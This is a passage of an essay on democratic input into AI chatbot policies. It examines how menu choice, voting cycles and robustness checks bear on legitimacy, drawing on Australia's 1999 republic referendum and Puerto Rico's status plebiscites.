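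A developer seeking better data might also give some people's rankings more weight than others'. For example, doctors' rankings might predict informed opinion about drug questions better than other people's do. Estlund rejects a similar proposal to give educated citizens extra votes, even though he accepts that a good education helps people govern wisely. He argues that others could reasonably suspect educated people of having biases, perhaps ones nobody has identified, that do more harm than their education does good. This objection is weaker against a developer that only wants an estimate and can test whether giving doctors more weight improves it. But if the developer had told participants that they were deciding the policy, a better estimate wouldn't be enough to justify giving doctors extra votes.

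## Who writes the options and who makes the final decision

Riker and Mackie disagree with proceduralists about whether a result's authority depends on how stable it is or on who had the power to change it. Suppose a company writes four chatbot policies without consulting anyone, and the public's favorite stays the same no matter which options outsiders add or remove. Mackie would have little objection, but a proceduralist might say that the company alone decided what people could choose from. Now suppose members of the public write the options, everyone has an equal chance to propose one, and majority preferences form a cycle. Riker would call the winner meaningless, while a proceduralist could defend it.

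### Whether choosing the options is part of the procedure

Even if everyone's vote counts equally, a developer who chooses the order of the votes can pick the winner when majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). The developer then has more power over the outcome than any voter. Kolodny's and Christiano's arguments both count against such inequality, so a proceduralist has reason to apply the demand for fairness to the order of the votes as well as to the voting itself.

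Proceduralists also have to care about how much a result depends on the options offered, though for a different reason than Riker's. The more the result depends on the options, the more power goes to whoever writes them.

A fair vote needs fairly chosen options, but they don't have to be chosen by another vote. Choosing them that way seems to start a regress, because that vote would need its own fairly chosen options. Organizers can instead take nominations from anyone, draw options at random, or announce a rule for including them before anybody knows how people will vote. Someone who writes the options without knowing what people prefer may still change the result, but can't deliberately move it toward the outcome they want.

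### Slanted, well-meant and open menus

The organizer of the drinks reception slanted his menu on purpose. If the guests repeat the count without the drinks he added, they can see that his additions decided the outcome, but not that he intended this, because a host who just liked gin and whisky could have written the same list. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as earlier drafts, private polling, or a record of who rejected which options and why.

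More often, a developer's staff write the options in good faith. Suppose they choose four responses that they think cover the range of opinion, and a different four produce another winner. The staff's choice of options then decided the result, and the participants had no say in that choice. The staff can say they didn't know which side the first set would favor. But once the developer has seen both results, choosing between the sets means choosing the winner. A developer that checks its result with a second set of options should therefore decide beforehand what it will do if the two results differ.

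When participants can add options themselves, the losers have less reason to complain about a failed check, since anyone who wanted the missing option could have proposed it. This depends on how open the list of options was. For example, in Anthropic's vote on principles, early voters never saw some of the statements that later participants added, and moderators removed others. Participants can also add near-copies of an option as easily as an organizer can, and if a few of these change the winner, the voting rule is at fault. There may be no one to blame if the check fails because majority preferences form a cycle.

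### Australia's 1999 republic referendum

Australia's vote on becoming a republic shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. On November 6, 1999, the ballot asked voters whether to replace the Queen and her representative, the governor-general, with a president appointed by two-thirds of Parliament. As Higley and McAllister report in *Elite division and voter confusion* (2002), 54.9% voted No, and No won in all six states. Yet in polls from 1997 and 1998, about half of voters had favored a republic and about a third the monarchy.

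Just after the referendum, researchers asked voters which of three arrangements they would choose first. A republic with a president elected by the people got 55%, one with a president appointed by Parliament got 21%, and keeping the Queen got 24%. Among No voters, 49% wanted an elected president and 48% wanted the Queen.

The survey also asked for second preferences, and the law lecturer John Pyke used these to estimate how people would vote on other ballots. He describes the results in *Conservative voters are surprisingly direct*.

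| Choice on the ballot | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Appointed president or the Queen | 45% for an appointed president |
| Elected president or the Queen | 69% for an elected president |
| Elected president or appointed president | At least 53% for an elected president |

The 45% matches the actual Yes vote, which is some reason to trust the method. If the other figures are also about right, there was no majority cycle, and an elected president, which wasn't on the ballot, was a Condorcet winner.

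Polling before the vote also suggests that the options made a large difference. According to Orme's *Howard's Australian Republic* (1999), an August poll found that less than a third of voters supported the question as the government then worded it, but 57% supported a version that didn't specify how Australia would choose its president. Over two-thirds supported direct election.

The 69% is probably too high as a forecast, because nobody had yet run a campaign against an elected president. Support for a republic was high at the start of 1999 and fell steadily once the Yes and No campaigns began. Supporters of direct election also disagreed about how it should work and might have divided again over any particular proposal.

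### Who chose the republican model

More than one person shaped the options in the Australian referendum. Only the national government can start a constitutional referendum, but it first held a convention in February 1998. The Australian Electoral Commission's *1999 Referendum Report and Statistics* records that voters elected half of the 152 delegates by postal ballot and the government appointed the other half. The prime minister, John Howard, set the convention's questions, including which republican model should go to the voters.

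According to Griffith (1999), in *Constitutional Monarchy or Republic?*, the delegates considered four models and rejected the two in which the people would have elected the president. They supported a republic in principle by 89 to 52, with 11 abstentions. They then backed the model with an appointed president by only 73 to 57, with 22 abstentions, so the model put to voters had the support of slightly less than half the delegates. Howard had promised a referendum if "clear support" emerged for one model, but he never explained what would count as clear.

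Howard wanted to keep the monarchy, and his government wrote the question. The first version mentioned that Parliament would choose the president but not that the president would replace the Queen. A parliamentary committee proposed a version that mentioned the Queen's replacement but not how the president would be chosen. The final question included both. Higley and McAllister say that Howard gave way because his ministers were divided and he needed votes in the Senate.

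They also say that Howard used his position to undermine the referendum, which would mean the options were slanted on purpose. But republicans themselves had championed the appointed president. The Australian Republican Movement thought that direct election would require much larger constitutional changes and turn a ceremonial office into a partisan one, and it feared that voters would reject it. Their choice looks more like a mistake made in good faith. The convention was also partly open, since supporters of direct election could stand as delegates and some won seats. A robustness check would show that the choice of model mattered a great deal, but not how much of the blame belongs to Howard.

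The ballot's second question may have affected the first. Voters also voted on a new preamble to the constitution, which 60.7% rejected, and McAllister's *Elections without cues* (2001) concludes that asking both questions together reduced the vote for a republic.

### How each side treats the result

Republicans point to the missing option. In the University of Queensland's *Fifty percent of November's 'No' vote pro-Republic* (2000), lead survey researcher David Gow said the real issue had been the type of republic. The Australian Republic Movement's *1999* adds that the convention agreed on the model but not the wording, which the Howard government finalized. Monarchists emphasize the size of the defeat, which Flint calls a landslide in *The 1999 Referendum*, noting that 72% of electorates voted No.

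Both sides have their facts right, and they agree about the legal effect. The republican movement calls the referendum unsuccessful, not void. So the result kept its authority over what the constitution would say, even though another ballot would probably have produced a different one. But it lost much of its value as evidence of what Australians wanted. A monarchist can truthfully say that voters rejected the republic on offer, but not that most of them preferred the Queen to any republic.

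The 1999 survey also does not show what Australians want now. YouGov's *25 years after the referendum support for a republic declines* found that between September 2023 and October 2024, the share who wanted Australia to remain a monarchy after the King's death rose from 35% to 43%, while the share who wanted a republic as soon as possible fell from 32% to 23%.

A second vote might have solved the problem in 1999. Days before the referendum, The Independent reported that the opposition leader, Kim Beazley, was offering supporters of direct election a later vote on it. That vote depended on Yes winning first and Beazley's party winning the next general election. Inside Story quotes a more secure version from the law professor Jeremy Gans, who would write the follow-up referendum into the constitutional amendment. Voters who expected a second vote could see that a Yes would probably lead to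 an elected president, which, judging by Pyke's figures, 69% preferred to the Queen. A developer could similarly adopt the winning policy for a fixed period and commit to a later vote between that policy and its strongest omitted rival.

### Deciding directly and being listened to

The referendum was binding, so the government couldn't declare a republic after voters rejected the proposal. Most public input on AI is advisory, and the developer interprets it before deciding what to do. Ingham argues that this difference matters more than Riker realized, and that Riker drew nearly the opposite of the right conclusion from majority cycles.

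Ingham compares citizens to someone in a taxi. A driver controls where the car goes by steering it, even if the driver's wishes are inconsistent and the car ends up going in circles. A passenger instead controls the destination if the driver would have gone wherever the passenger wanted. But if the passenger prefers the station to the airport, the airport to the harbor, and the harbor to the station, it isn't clear what following the passenger's wishes would mean.

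Citizens who make laws in an assembly are like the driver. They control the law because it results from their votes, even if their preferences form a cycle. Ingham finds this idea in Thomas Hobbes, for whom the will of the people in a democracy was whatever the assembly enacted. Citizens who leave decisions to officials are like the passenger. To show that they still have control, we have to explain what it means for officials to do what the citizens want, which is difficult when the citizens' preferences form a cycle.

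Ingham says that any account of responsiveness that covers cycles has at least one of three faults: the government sometimes treats people unequally, chooses a policy that everyone thinks is worse than another, or switches from one policy to a second just when the first has gained support relative to the second.

Plurality voting can switch the result from one option to another even when more people than before prefer the first to the second. In the original chatbot cycle, declining (C) overtakes answering fully (A) if four supporters of answering with warnings (B) move C into first place. Suppose a fifth B supporter keeps B first but moves A above C. The developer still switches from A to C, although one more person than before prefers A to C, so it would be strange to describe the switch as responding to what people want.

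A developer that keeps the final decision takes requests from the public, as a taxi driver takes directions from a passenger. Cycles in majority preferences therefore weaken the claim "we did what the public asked" more than the claim "the public decided", and most developers can make only the first claim.

Ingham thinks people may value direct control partly because it gives everyone an equal share, and partly because it is risky to hand decisions to someone whose interests may conflict with one's own, though he doesn't claim that direct control is always desirable. His argument also assumes that the assembly can pass any law, within limits. Australians voted directly in 1999, but they could only block the government's proposal, not replace it with one for an elected president. A binding vote gives people full control of the kind Ingham describes only if they also control the options.

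### Control by several majorities at once

Ingham's later work suggests how the public could still have control. *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2018) argues that several overlapping majorities can control officials at the same time, even if there is no single popular will. An earlier article, *Social Choice and Popular Control* (2016), describes a model in which majorities keep this control even when officials are only dividing up resources and every possible division would lose a majority vote to another.

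The taxi example suggests how several groups could control the same decision. Say that a majority has control if the developer would adopt whatever option all its members ranked first. Among 100 people, any two majorities share at least two members. Two majorities therefore can't unite behind different first choices, because the shared members would have to rank both options first. So the developer can give every majority control without facing contradictory demands. In the original cycle, no option is the first choice of more than 35 people, so no majority is united and the developer has to decide in some other way. Each majority still has control in the sense that the developer would have adopted its first choice if its members had agreed on one.

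A result can be stable without the public having any control over it. Suppose 80 people in 100 rank declining first on every menu anyone tries, and the developer chooses declining because its lawyers had already insisted on it. The result passes the robustness check, but the public had no control, since the developer would have made the same choice whatever people said. When majority preferences form a cycle, the public can have some control even though the result fails the check.

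Outsiders can check whether the public had control by looking at cases where it disagreed with the developer. OpenAI adopted only some of the changes its 2025 exercise suggested, so the participants had influence, but even a majority of them couldn't count on getting its way. They also couldn't vote the company out, so they would have needed some other assurance, such as a public promise to adopt any option that most of them ranked first. Even that promise would have let them choose only among the options they were offered.

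### The developer's reasons for keeping the decision

Developers have good reason not to make such promises lightly, because some of the choices are technical. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue for public input at every stage of building an AI system, but they accept that the details of a model's architecture are usually too specialized for the public to decide directly. They add that people may still have views about what the architecture affects, such as the system's bias or energy use.

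Most questions about a chatbot's behavior require both expert judgment and value judgment. Pharmacologists should decide whether two drugs are dangerous together, but it is mainly a question of values whether an adult who asks for a plain answer should have to read a warning first. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues make the same distinction in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), and point out that citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex problems with help from experts.

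Developers also know things that participants don't. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® on the Referendum to make Australia a Republic* reports that, weeks before the 1999 vote, support for Yes rose from 57% to 73% after participants learned about the proposal and discussed it. A developer could reasonably conclude that an uninformed majority is a poor guide. But the poll also supports informing people before asking them, since the participants needed only a weekend. The developer has a stronger case for deciding by itself when it can't share the relevant information, such as how to get around a safeguard it hasn't fixed yet.

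Safety limits are harder to leave to the public, because rankings of single responses don't show how people might exploit a permissive rule. A developer would be irresponsible to promise to adopt any winning policy, however dangerous. But it doesn't need a general right to overrule the public if it announces before the consultation which policies it will not adopt and why.

Finally, a developer accused of breaking a promise can fairly reply that it only asked for advice. If it told participants that their answers were one consideration among several, it doesn't wrong them by choosing something else. But it can't then defend the policy by saying that the public chose it. If it wants to call the policy the public's own, it has to accept more of the obligations that come with letting the public decide.

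Even advice can lose its meaning before it reaches the people who decide. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Simone Noveck warns governments that whenever AI summarizes public comments, the summary determines which views officials see. She wants people to be able to trace a summary back to the original comments and challenge it. The same safeguards would suit a company that uses a model to turn rankings into rules.

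Someone also has to decide which questions are technical. If the developer decides this alone, it can remove any question from public control by calling it a matter for experts. Bachmann and colleagues would therefore have the public decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences get at each stage, perhaps through a council advised by experts.

### What handing over more of the decision would involve

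Ovadya and colleagues set out six Democracy Levels, which measure how much power an organization has transferred to a democratic process. The levels build on each other.

| Level | What the public process does | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Gives advice | The question, the interpretation and the decision |
| 2 | Writes a specific rule that takes effect by default | Changes and vetoes, under a process or criteria set in advance |
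| 3 | Makes a binding decision | When to hold a process and what it covers |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition arises | The conditions and the subject area |
| 5 | Decides when and how to use such processes | Matters outside the agreed area |

By this measure, Anthropic's vote on principles was at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues say it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how to merge, reword, and accept or reject the public's statements. The same process could have reached level 3 with a binding commitment to adopt the outcome.

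A company could use different levels for different decisions, such as level 2 for releasing a model and level 4 for the rules it trains the model on. It could also make a decision binding for only two years. At level 3, the company can still refuse to do something if a process agreed on beforehand finds it illegal or technically impossible.

A high level doesn't guarantee a good process. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4 for those cases, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately. Among other things, they ask whether participants are informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether both the people who propose decisions and those who make them are representative. They warn that giving more power to a poor process can commit an organization to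 a bad decision.

Their warning applies especially when participants choose from a list of options written by someone else. By their definitions, the Australian referendum was roughly at level 3, because the result was binding but the government decided when to hold the vote and what to ask. If the vote had only been advisory, the government could have noticed that the most popular option was missing and asked again. Because the vote was binding, the government couldn't correct the mistake that way. A developer that made a vote on its own four options binding would give up its power to correct a bad list without giving participants the power to write a better one. It should let participants change the options first, or at the same time.

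Ovadya and colleagues also suggest that a company keep more of a decision for itself in emergencies, when conditions change fast, and when technical choices are tightly connected. They see a stronger moral case for handing the decision over when it affects outsiders, when those people can't easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. The tone of a chatbot hardly meets these conditions, since a user who dislikes it can change a setting or use another product. Rules about whether a chatbot may help with mass manipulation meet all of them, because a person can be manipulated without using the chatbot. Yet these are also the rules that developers have the strongest safety reasons to decide themselves.

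## Whether a failed check should void public input or reduce its weight

Suppose a developer promises to adopt whatever policy the public chooses for medically risky questions, and answering fully (A) wins the vote. The developer then repeats the vote with another reasonable set of options, and declining (C) wins. The developer could void the result and decide the matter itself. It could still count the vote for A but give it less weight than if A had won both times. Or it could look for a conclusion that both votes support, such as the rejection of some other policy, and treat only that as the public's decision.

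### What a strict check demands

How often a developer faces this choice depends on how strict the check is. Under the strictest rule, a winning option keeps its authority only if it wins on every menu that contains it, including those with just one rival. If a majority vote settles each pair, the option has to beat every rival head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner. No option in the chatbot cycle can pass, because A loses to C, C loses to B (answering with warnings), and B loses to A.

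Even a Condorcet winner can fail the check if the voting rule is poor. In the example with two kinds of warning, the short one beat both alternatives head to head, but a plurality vote among all three chose the "no warning" option. A strict check therefore also requires a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. With such a rule, and people whose rankings don't change with the menu, the developer only has to compare an option with each of its rivals, one at a time. For an option on a list of 20, that means 19 comparisons instead of testing all 524,287 menus that include it and at least one rival.

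This test is fairly easy to pass with a short list and a large public, since fewer than 1% of the ranked-ballot elections that Todd and Volić examined lacked a Condorcet winner. But some reasonable menus include options that nobody has written yet, and when policies vary in several ways at once, a majority would almost always prefer some other policy to the winner. A developer that voided every result failing the strict check would have to void most results about complicated policies, however well it ran the vote.

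The strict rule also voids a result no matter how little the winners differ. In the earlier example of a refusal setting from 0 to 10, the median person wanted 4, and 5 won on a menu of 0, 5 and 10. Adding 4 to the menu would make 5 lose, so the strict rule would void a result only one step from the median. It would also void some sound results by chance. If a developer repeats a sound vote ten times with new samples and menus, and each repeat has an independent 5% chance of producing the wrong winner, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

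A developer could get its results past the check by asking only yes-or-no questions. Such a question has just one menu of two options, so its result passes automatically unless critics can suggest other menus. Australia's republic ballot would have passed this way, although it left out the most popular option. Somebody other than the developer should therefore have a say in which menus count as reasonable. A usable check also needs some tolerance for small differences and chance variation.

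### Whether authority comes in degrees

Counting a result for less is a compromise that assumes authority can be partial, and it isn't clear that it can. Most philosophers treat legitimacy as something an institution either has or lacks. Many of them think of it as a right to rule, which one either has or doesn't. A growing minority says that legitimacy comes in degrees. Brinkmann (2024), in *Degrees of Legitimacy*, names more than a dozen philosophers and legal scholars who hold this view, including Christopher Zurn, Amanda Greene and Samantha Besson. He finds that only four have offered anything like a worked-out account: Charles Larmore, José Luis Martí, Lucia Rafanelli and Andrea Sangiovanni.

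Brinkmann asks what an institution has more of when it has more legitimacy. He starts from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's idea that a seemingly single right is usually a bundle of simpler ones. Someone who owns a pen has a liberty to use it, a claim that others not take it, and a power to sell it. If the right to rule is also a bundle, more legitimacy could mean a bigger bundle, and the problem is how to measure its size.

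Width proposals measure legitimacy by the number of people an institution has the right to rule. Taken literally, this makes the United States more legitimate than Germany just because it has more people. Counting the *share* of its population that a state rightly rules avoids this, but then a state could become more legitimate by abandoning people it had treated badly. Similarly, a developer could give its consultation perfect width by applying the result only to the people who took part. Brinkmann's more basic objection is that width leaves out how much an institution affects the people it rules.

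Some proposals measure depth by counting the rights an institution has over each person, but those rights have no fixed number. For example, the right to ask a friend for a favor includes the right to ask for it on Tuesday at 3 p.m., the right to ask for help painting a particular wall yellow at that time, and so on without end. Other authors instead rank a few types of right, from a bare liberty to use force up to a power to make law. This gives only three or four levels, too few to compare one liberal democracy with another.

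Under weight proposals, an institution's legitimacy depends on how much its rights matter. An institution might be more legitimate if it has the right to affect people's lives more, but the international tribunal that handles disputes about the sea seems highly legitimate despite its narrow job. Measuring impact relative to an institution's purpose would help with the tribunal but not much with states, because people disagree about what a state is for. Brinkmann also considers measuring how much an institution's rights promote its own ability to act, but objects that this builds a disputed theory of rights into the meaning of legitimacy.

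Martí and Sangiovanni tie an institution's legitimacy to how it changes people's reasons for acting. Martí suggests that people owe more duties, or stronger ones, to a more legitimate institution. Sangiovanni adds that its decisions exclude a wider range of competing reasons. Brinkmann replies with the case of a morally dubious government that orders a necessary quarantine in a pandemic. Its citizens have very strong reasons to obey, but only because they shouldn't infect other people, and the government has gained no right to rule them. Defenders of the approach could respond by counting only the reasons that come from the right to rule. But some theorists deny that institutions give people reasons in this direct way, and on their view the revised definition would make every institution almost completely illegitimate.

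The quarantine case has a close parallel in AI consultations. If the public votes for a chatbot to warn people about a lethal drug combination, the developer has a very strong reason to include the warning, but that reason was nearly as strong before anyone voted. So the strength of the reason doesn't show how much authority the vote had.

Brinkmann doesn't think any of his objections is insurmountable. He puts the burden of proof on those who believe legitimacy comes in degrees, and he allows that an account limited to one kind of institution might work. His standard is high because he wants a definition that people with very different theories of legitimacy could share. A developer that only wants to know what to do after a failed check can use a definition that meets a lower standard.

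### Raz on replacing reasons

Joseph Raz's theory of authority raises a more specific problem for discounting. Raz thinks an authoritative decision replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on. If he is right, a developer that weighs the vote for A against its medical advisers' objection has stopped treating the vote as an authority on that point, however much weight it gives the vote.

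Raz also offers a test of legitimate authority, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone should normally accept an authority if following its directives is likely to make them act better on the reasons that already apply to them than using their own judgment would. Suppose there are two possible policies, each equally likely to be right, and the developer picks the right one 70% of the time. Public consultations pick it 80% of the time when they pass a robustness check and 60% when they fail. If the public's mistakes are independent of the developer's, then when the two disagree, the public is right 63% of the time if the result passed the check and 39% if it failed.

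By Raz's test, the developer should follow a public result that passes, even when it feels sure the public is wrong, and shouldn't treat one that fails as binding. A consultation that was right 71% of the time would have authority over this developer, but at 69% it would have none. So a failed check can remove a result's authority, but it doesn't just reduce it.

The test depends on the developer's actual reliability, and companies probably overrate their own judgment. Waldron would also consider the test incomplete, since he thinks an equal vote deserves respect even when a single expert would do better. But he too treats a fair vote as settling the matter, not as one consideration to weigh against the losers' objections.

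### How weight can shrink

The weight of public input has no such threshold. A result that has lost its authority can still be evidence of what people want. A second menu can strengthen or weaken that evidence by degrees, as in the earlier probability example. The developer may also have some reason to give people what they want just because they want it, and that reason is stronger when more people want it.

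How much weight a result should lose depends on why it failed the check. In the example with two kinds of warning, the plurality win for no warning should lose nearly all its weight, because 60 people in 100 ranked that option last. The short warning should lose none, since it failed only under a bad voting rule. In the cycle, the claim that A is the public's favorite should lose a lot of weight, but the finding that 67 people prefer A to B should keep its weight. If the wording changed people's answers, the developer has reason to doubt even the pairwise comparisons. A fixed penalty, such as counting every failed result at half weight, would be wrong in most of these cases.

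A developer that wants something between full authority and mere advice could adapt Sangiovanni's idea about excluded reasons. Before the vote, it could announce that a result that passes the check will override every objection except its legal duties and a published list of safety limits. A result that fails would still override concerns about cost and convenience, but not the warnings of the developer's medical advisers. The failed result would still replace the reasons it overrides, as Raz requires, but it would override fewer of them. Any such list would be somewhat arbitrary, which is one of Brinkmann's objections to measuring legitimacy with lists of rights. That matters less here because the list is a promise the public can hold the company to, not a definition of legitimacy.

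### Keeping what every menu supports

Public input can rule out some options even when a cycle leaves the choice among the others unsettled. Suppose the developer drops the earlier D, which came with an advertisement, and adds a different D to the original cycle. Under the new D, the chatbot tells everyone that their drugs are safe to combine, without checking, and all 100 people rank this policy last.

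| Options on the menu | Winner |
|---|---|
| D and any one other option | The other option, 100–0 |
| A and B, with or without D | A, 67–33 over B |
| B and C, with or without D | B, 68–32 over C |
| A and C, with or without D | C, 65–35 over A |
| A, B and C, with or without D | A, B or C, depending on the voting rule |

Each of A, B and C loses on some menu, but D loses on every menu that includes another option. The developer can therefore truthfully say that the public has ruled out D, though it has not chosen among the other three. This would still be true if people weren't unanimous. If 90 people ranked D last and the other 10 ranked it first, D would still lose every head-to-head vote by 90 to 10, as well as any plurality vote.

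The version with an advertisement is harder to exclude. All 100 people prefer a plain full answer to it, but 67 of them prefer it to an answer with warnings, so it wins when those are the only two options. The preference for the plain full answer over the version with an advertisement holds on every menu, but it doesn't justify a ban on the advertisement. It only implies that the developer shouldn't add one if the chatbot can give a full answer without it.

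Looking for common ground works less well when people vote on packages of rules. Take the earlier example of three equal groups that each wanted one rule, on sources, definitions or experts, and disliked the other two. Suppose one menu offers a choice between no rules and the rules on sources and definitions, and another offers a choice between no rules and the rules on sources and experts. Both packages win by two to one because each gives two groups something they wanted. The rule on sources is in both, but two-thirds of people would rather have no rules than that rule alone. The developer would have to ask people about the common part separately before calling it the public's decision.

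Somebody still has to choose among A, B and C. The developer could use a voting rule that it announced in advance, draw lots, or choose for itself. If it chooses A itself, it can say that the public had not ruled A out, which is a more modest claim than that the public chose A.

### What each response encourages

Voiding a result hands the decision back to the developer, whose judgment has passed no such check. Majority votes among three executives can produce the same cycle as the public's if one ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Their answers may also change with the wording of a memo. A single executive with a fixed ranking would pass every check, because a fixed ranking can't form a cycle, but that is a poor reason to let one person decide for everyone. If instability is a reason to void the public's decision, the developer should at least test its own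 decision the same way.

Voiding the input also helps opponents of A, who need only one reasonable menu on which A loses. If the policy is complicated, there will nearly always be one, and the company's own lawyers can look for it as easily as outside critics can. Because the existing policy stays in force when the input is voided, people who prefer that policy have the most to gain from a failed check.

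If a failed check only reduces a result's weight, the developer has less reason to design the consultation well. A developer that prefers to decide for itself can write careless options, find that the result is unstable, and then give it little weight. It can also check only the results it dislikes. Suppose it runs 20 consultations, welcomes 10 of the results and dislikes the other 10, and half of each group would fail a check. If it checks only the results it dislikes, it can discount five of them and none of the results it welcomes. To prevent this, it would have to check every result in the same way and set the discounts before seeing any answers. If a result fails because the developer offered poor options, repeating the vote is fairer to the participants than discounting what they said.

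Keeping only the findings that every menu supports can also tempt a developer to manipulate the result. The developer can shrink the public's decision by adding menus, because each extra menu can remove a finding about the same options but never add one. It can also make the decision look bigger by adding absurd options, such as letting a chatbot call every drug combination safe, and announcing that the public rejected them, even though no consultation was needed to rule them out. Rejections are worth more when they rule out something the developer was seriously considering.

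### Puerto Rico's status votes

Puerto Rico has voted repeatedly on its relationship with the United States, and nearly every vote has led to a dispute about the options on the ballot. The votes are only advisory, because the island has been a US territory since 1898 and Congress can change its status by law whatever the voters choose. The New Progressive Party wants statehood, the Popular Democratic Party supports the current commonwealth status or an enhanced version of it, and the Independence Party wants a separate country. Pantojas-García (2026) reports in *Puerto Rico's seven status plebiscites* that pro-statehood governments organized six of the seven votes since 1967, and rejects the claim that these votes amount to a mandate for statehood.

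The table uses his figures and those in *Political Status of Puerto Rico* (Garrett, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report. The counted share for 2024 comes from Puerto Rico Report's *Puerto Rico 2024 election results certified at last*. Free association would make Puerto Rico an independent country with negotiated ties to the United States.

| Year | Choices on the ballot | Statehood's share of counted votes | Share if blank ballots count |
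|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Statehood, three other statuses, none of the above | 46.5% | – |
| 2012 (second question) | Statehood, independence, free association | 61.2% | 44.4% |
| 2017 | Statehood, independence or free association, current status | 97.2% | – |
| 2020 | Yes or no to statehood | 52.5% | 50.8% |
| 2024 | Statehood, independence, free association | 58.5% | 49.1% |

Puerto Rico's 1998 status ballot split commonwealth into two versions. Pantojas-García says that one sounded colonial and the other close to independence, and that a court ordered the government to add "none of the above". Supporters of commonwealth objected to how the ballot defined it and urged people to choose "none of the above", which won with 50.3%. Letting each party define its own status option in 1993 had not worked either, because a House report later called the winning commonwealth definition unconstitutional.

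*Political Status of Puerto Rico* (Bea and Garrett, 2009) describes how Congress responded to the 1998 vote. Four committee and subcommittee chairs wrote that the lack of majority consent called the current status into question. They were treating an otherwise inconclusive vote as evidence against that status, which was doubtful because many people who chose "none of the above" supported commonwealth and objected only to how the ballot described it. Congress also set aside $2.5 million for voter education and another choice on status, on condition that Puerto Rico's elections commission submit a spending plan developed by the three parties. The commission never submitted one, and the money went back to the Treasury.

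The 2012 ballot first asked whether Puerto Rico should keep its current status, and 54% said no. It then asked everyone to choose among three alternatives. The Popular Democratic Party told its supporters to leave that question blank, and almost 500,000 people left it blank. The island's legislature called the result inconclusive. Congress provided another $2.5 million for voter education and a new vote, without accepting statehood or declaring the 2012 vote void. This time the Justice Department had to approve the ballot before releasing the money.

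For the 2017 vote, Puerto Rico's pro-statehood government proposed a ballot without the current status, arguing that voters had already rejected it in 2012. The Justice Department didn't think the 2012 result justified leaving that option out and refused to approve the ballot, so the government added it under protest. The Independence Party, which had planned to take part, then boycotted the vote because the ballot now included what it regarded as a colonial status. The Popular Democratic Party boycotted it too. Turnout fell to 23%, and although statehood's share rose to 97.2%, its votes fell from about 834,000 in 2012 to about 500,000. Correcting the ballot had changed who voted, so comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of the options offered.

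The 2020 vote avoided most of these problems by asking only whether Congress should immediately admit Puerto Rico as a state. Statehood won a majority even with blank ballots counted. In December 2022 the House of Representatives voted 233 to 191 for a bill to hold a new vote among statehood, independence and free association, but not the current status, with a runoff if necessary. The Senate didn't take the bill up, and Senator Roger Wicker introduced a rival version that included a commonwealth option.

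Puerto Rico's government then offered the House's three options on the official 2024 ballot, the State Elections Commission of Puerto Rico's *Plebiscite on Status Alternatives of the Puerto Rico Status Act, HR 8393* (2024), without waiting for the Senate. People again disagreed about blank ballots. Puerto Rico Report points out that blanks did not count under the ballot's rules and that they can't show what a voter wanted. Pantojas-García treats them as protests because two parties had asked their supporters to cast them. Many probably were protests, but a blank ballot looks the same whether the voter is protesting or has no opinion.

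Together, the votes support the fairly modest conclusion that independence never reached 10%, with blank ballots counted, on the five ballots since 1967 that listed it by itself. Even this doesn't come from a proper robustness check, because the votes span 57 years and people's opinions changed along with the options offered. First choices also don't show how independence would do head to head against each of the other options.

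Nobody can be sure how much the disputed ballot options affected Congress. Garrett reports that members of both parties have generally wanted a clear consensus among Puerto Ricans before changing the island's status, and the disputes made it easy to say there wasn't one. But members also had other reasons not to act. Pantojas-García says that Republican leaders see statehood as a threat to the balance of power in Congress. The 2020 question was much clearer than the earlier ones, and the Senate still did nothing. The disputes probably gave reluctant members a good argument for not acting, which many of them would have done anyway. A company that dislikes the public's input could similarly use a failed check to justify ignoring it.

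In October 2026, Governor Jenniffer González formally asked for statehood, saying she was honoring the will of the people as expressed at the ballot box. Congress had still not approved any binding process (Jamaica Gleaner, *Puerto Rico governor formally requests US statehood*, 2026). Delgado (*Siete medidas del Senado han perseguido sin éxito convocar a un plebiscito*, 2026) reports that the money provided after the 2012 vote also remains unspent, and counts seven Senate measures that failed to bring about a federal vote.

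Members of Congress are now arguing about which options Puerto Rico's next status plebiscite should offer. In June 2026, Pablo José Hernández, who represents Puerto Rico in the House and leads the Popular Democratic Party, introduced a bill that would put the current status back on the ballot (El Nuevo Día, *Pablo José Hernández introduces bill for federal status plebiscite*, 2026). According to The San Juan Daily Star, Representatives Nydia Velázquez and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez attacked him for it because they don't think a process meant to end colonial rule should include an option to continue it. Representative Darren Soto plans a bill for 2027 that would leave the current status out again (Delgado, *In 2027, Darren Soto will renew efforts to hold a federal referendum*, 2026).

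Some earlier bills would have let an elected convention in Puerto Rico work out the options. Bea and Garrett note that a convention allows wider debate than a vote on a fixed list, but that its delegates might not agree on a status that could succeed politically.
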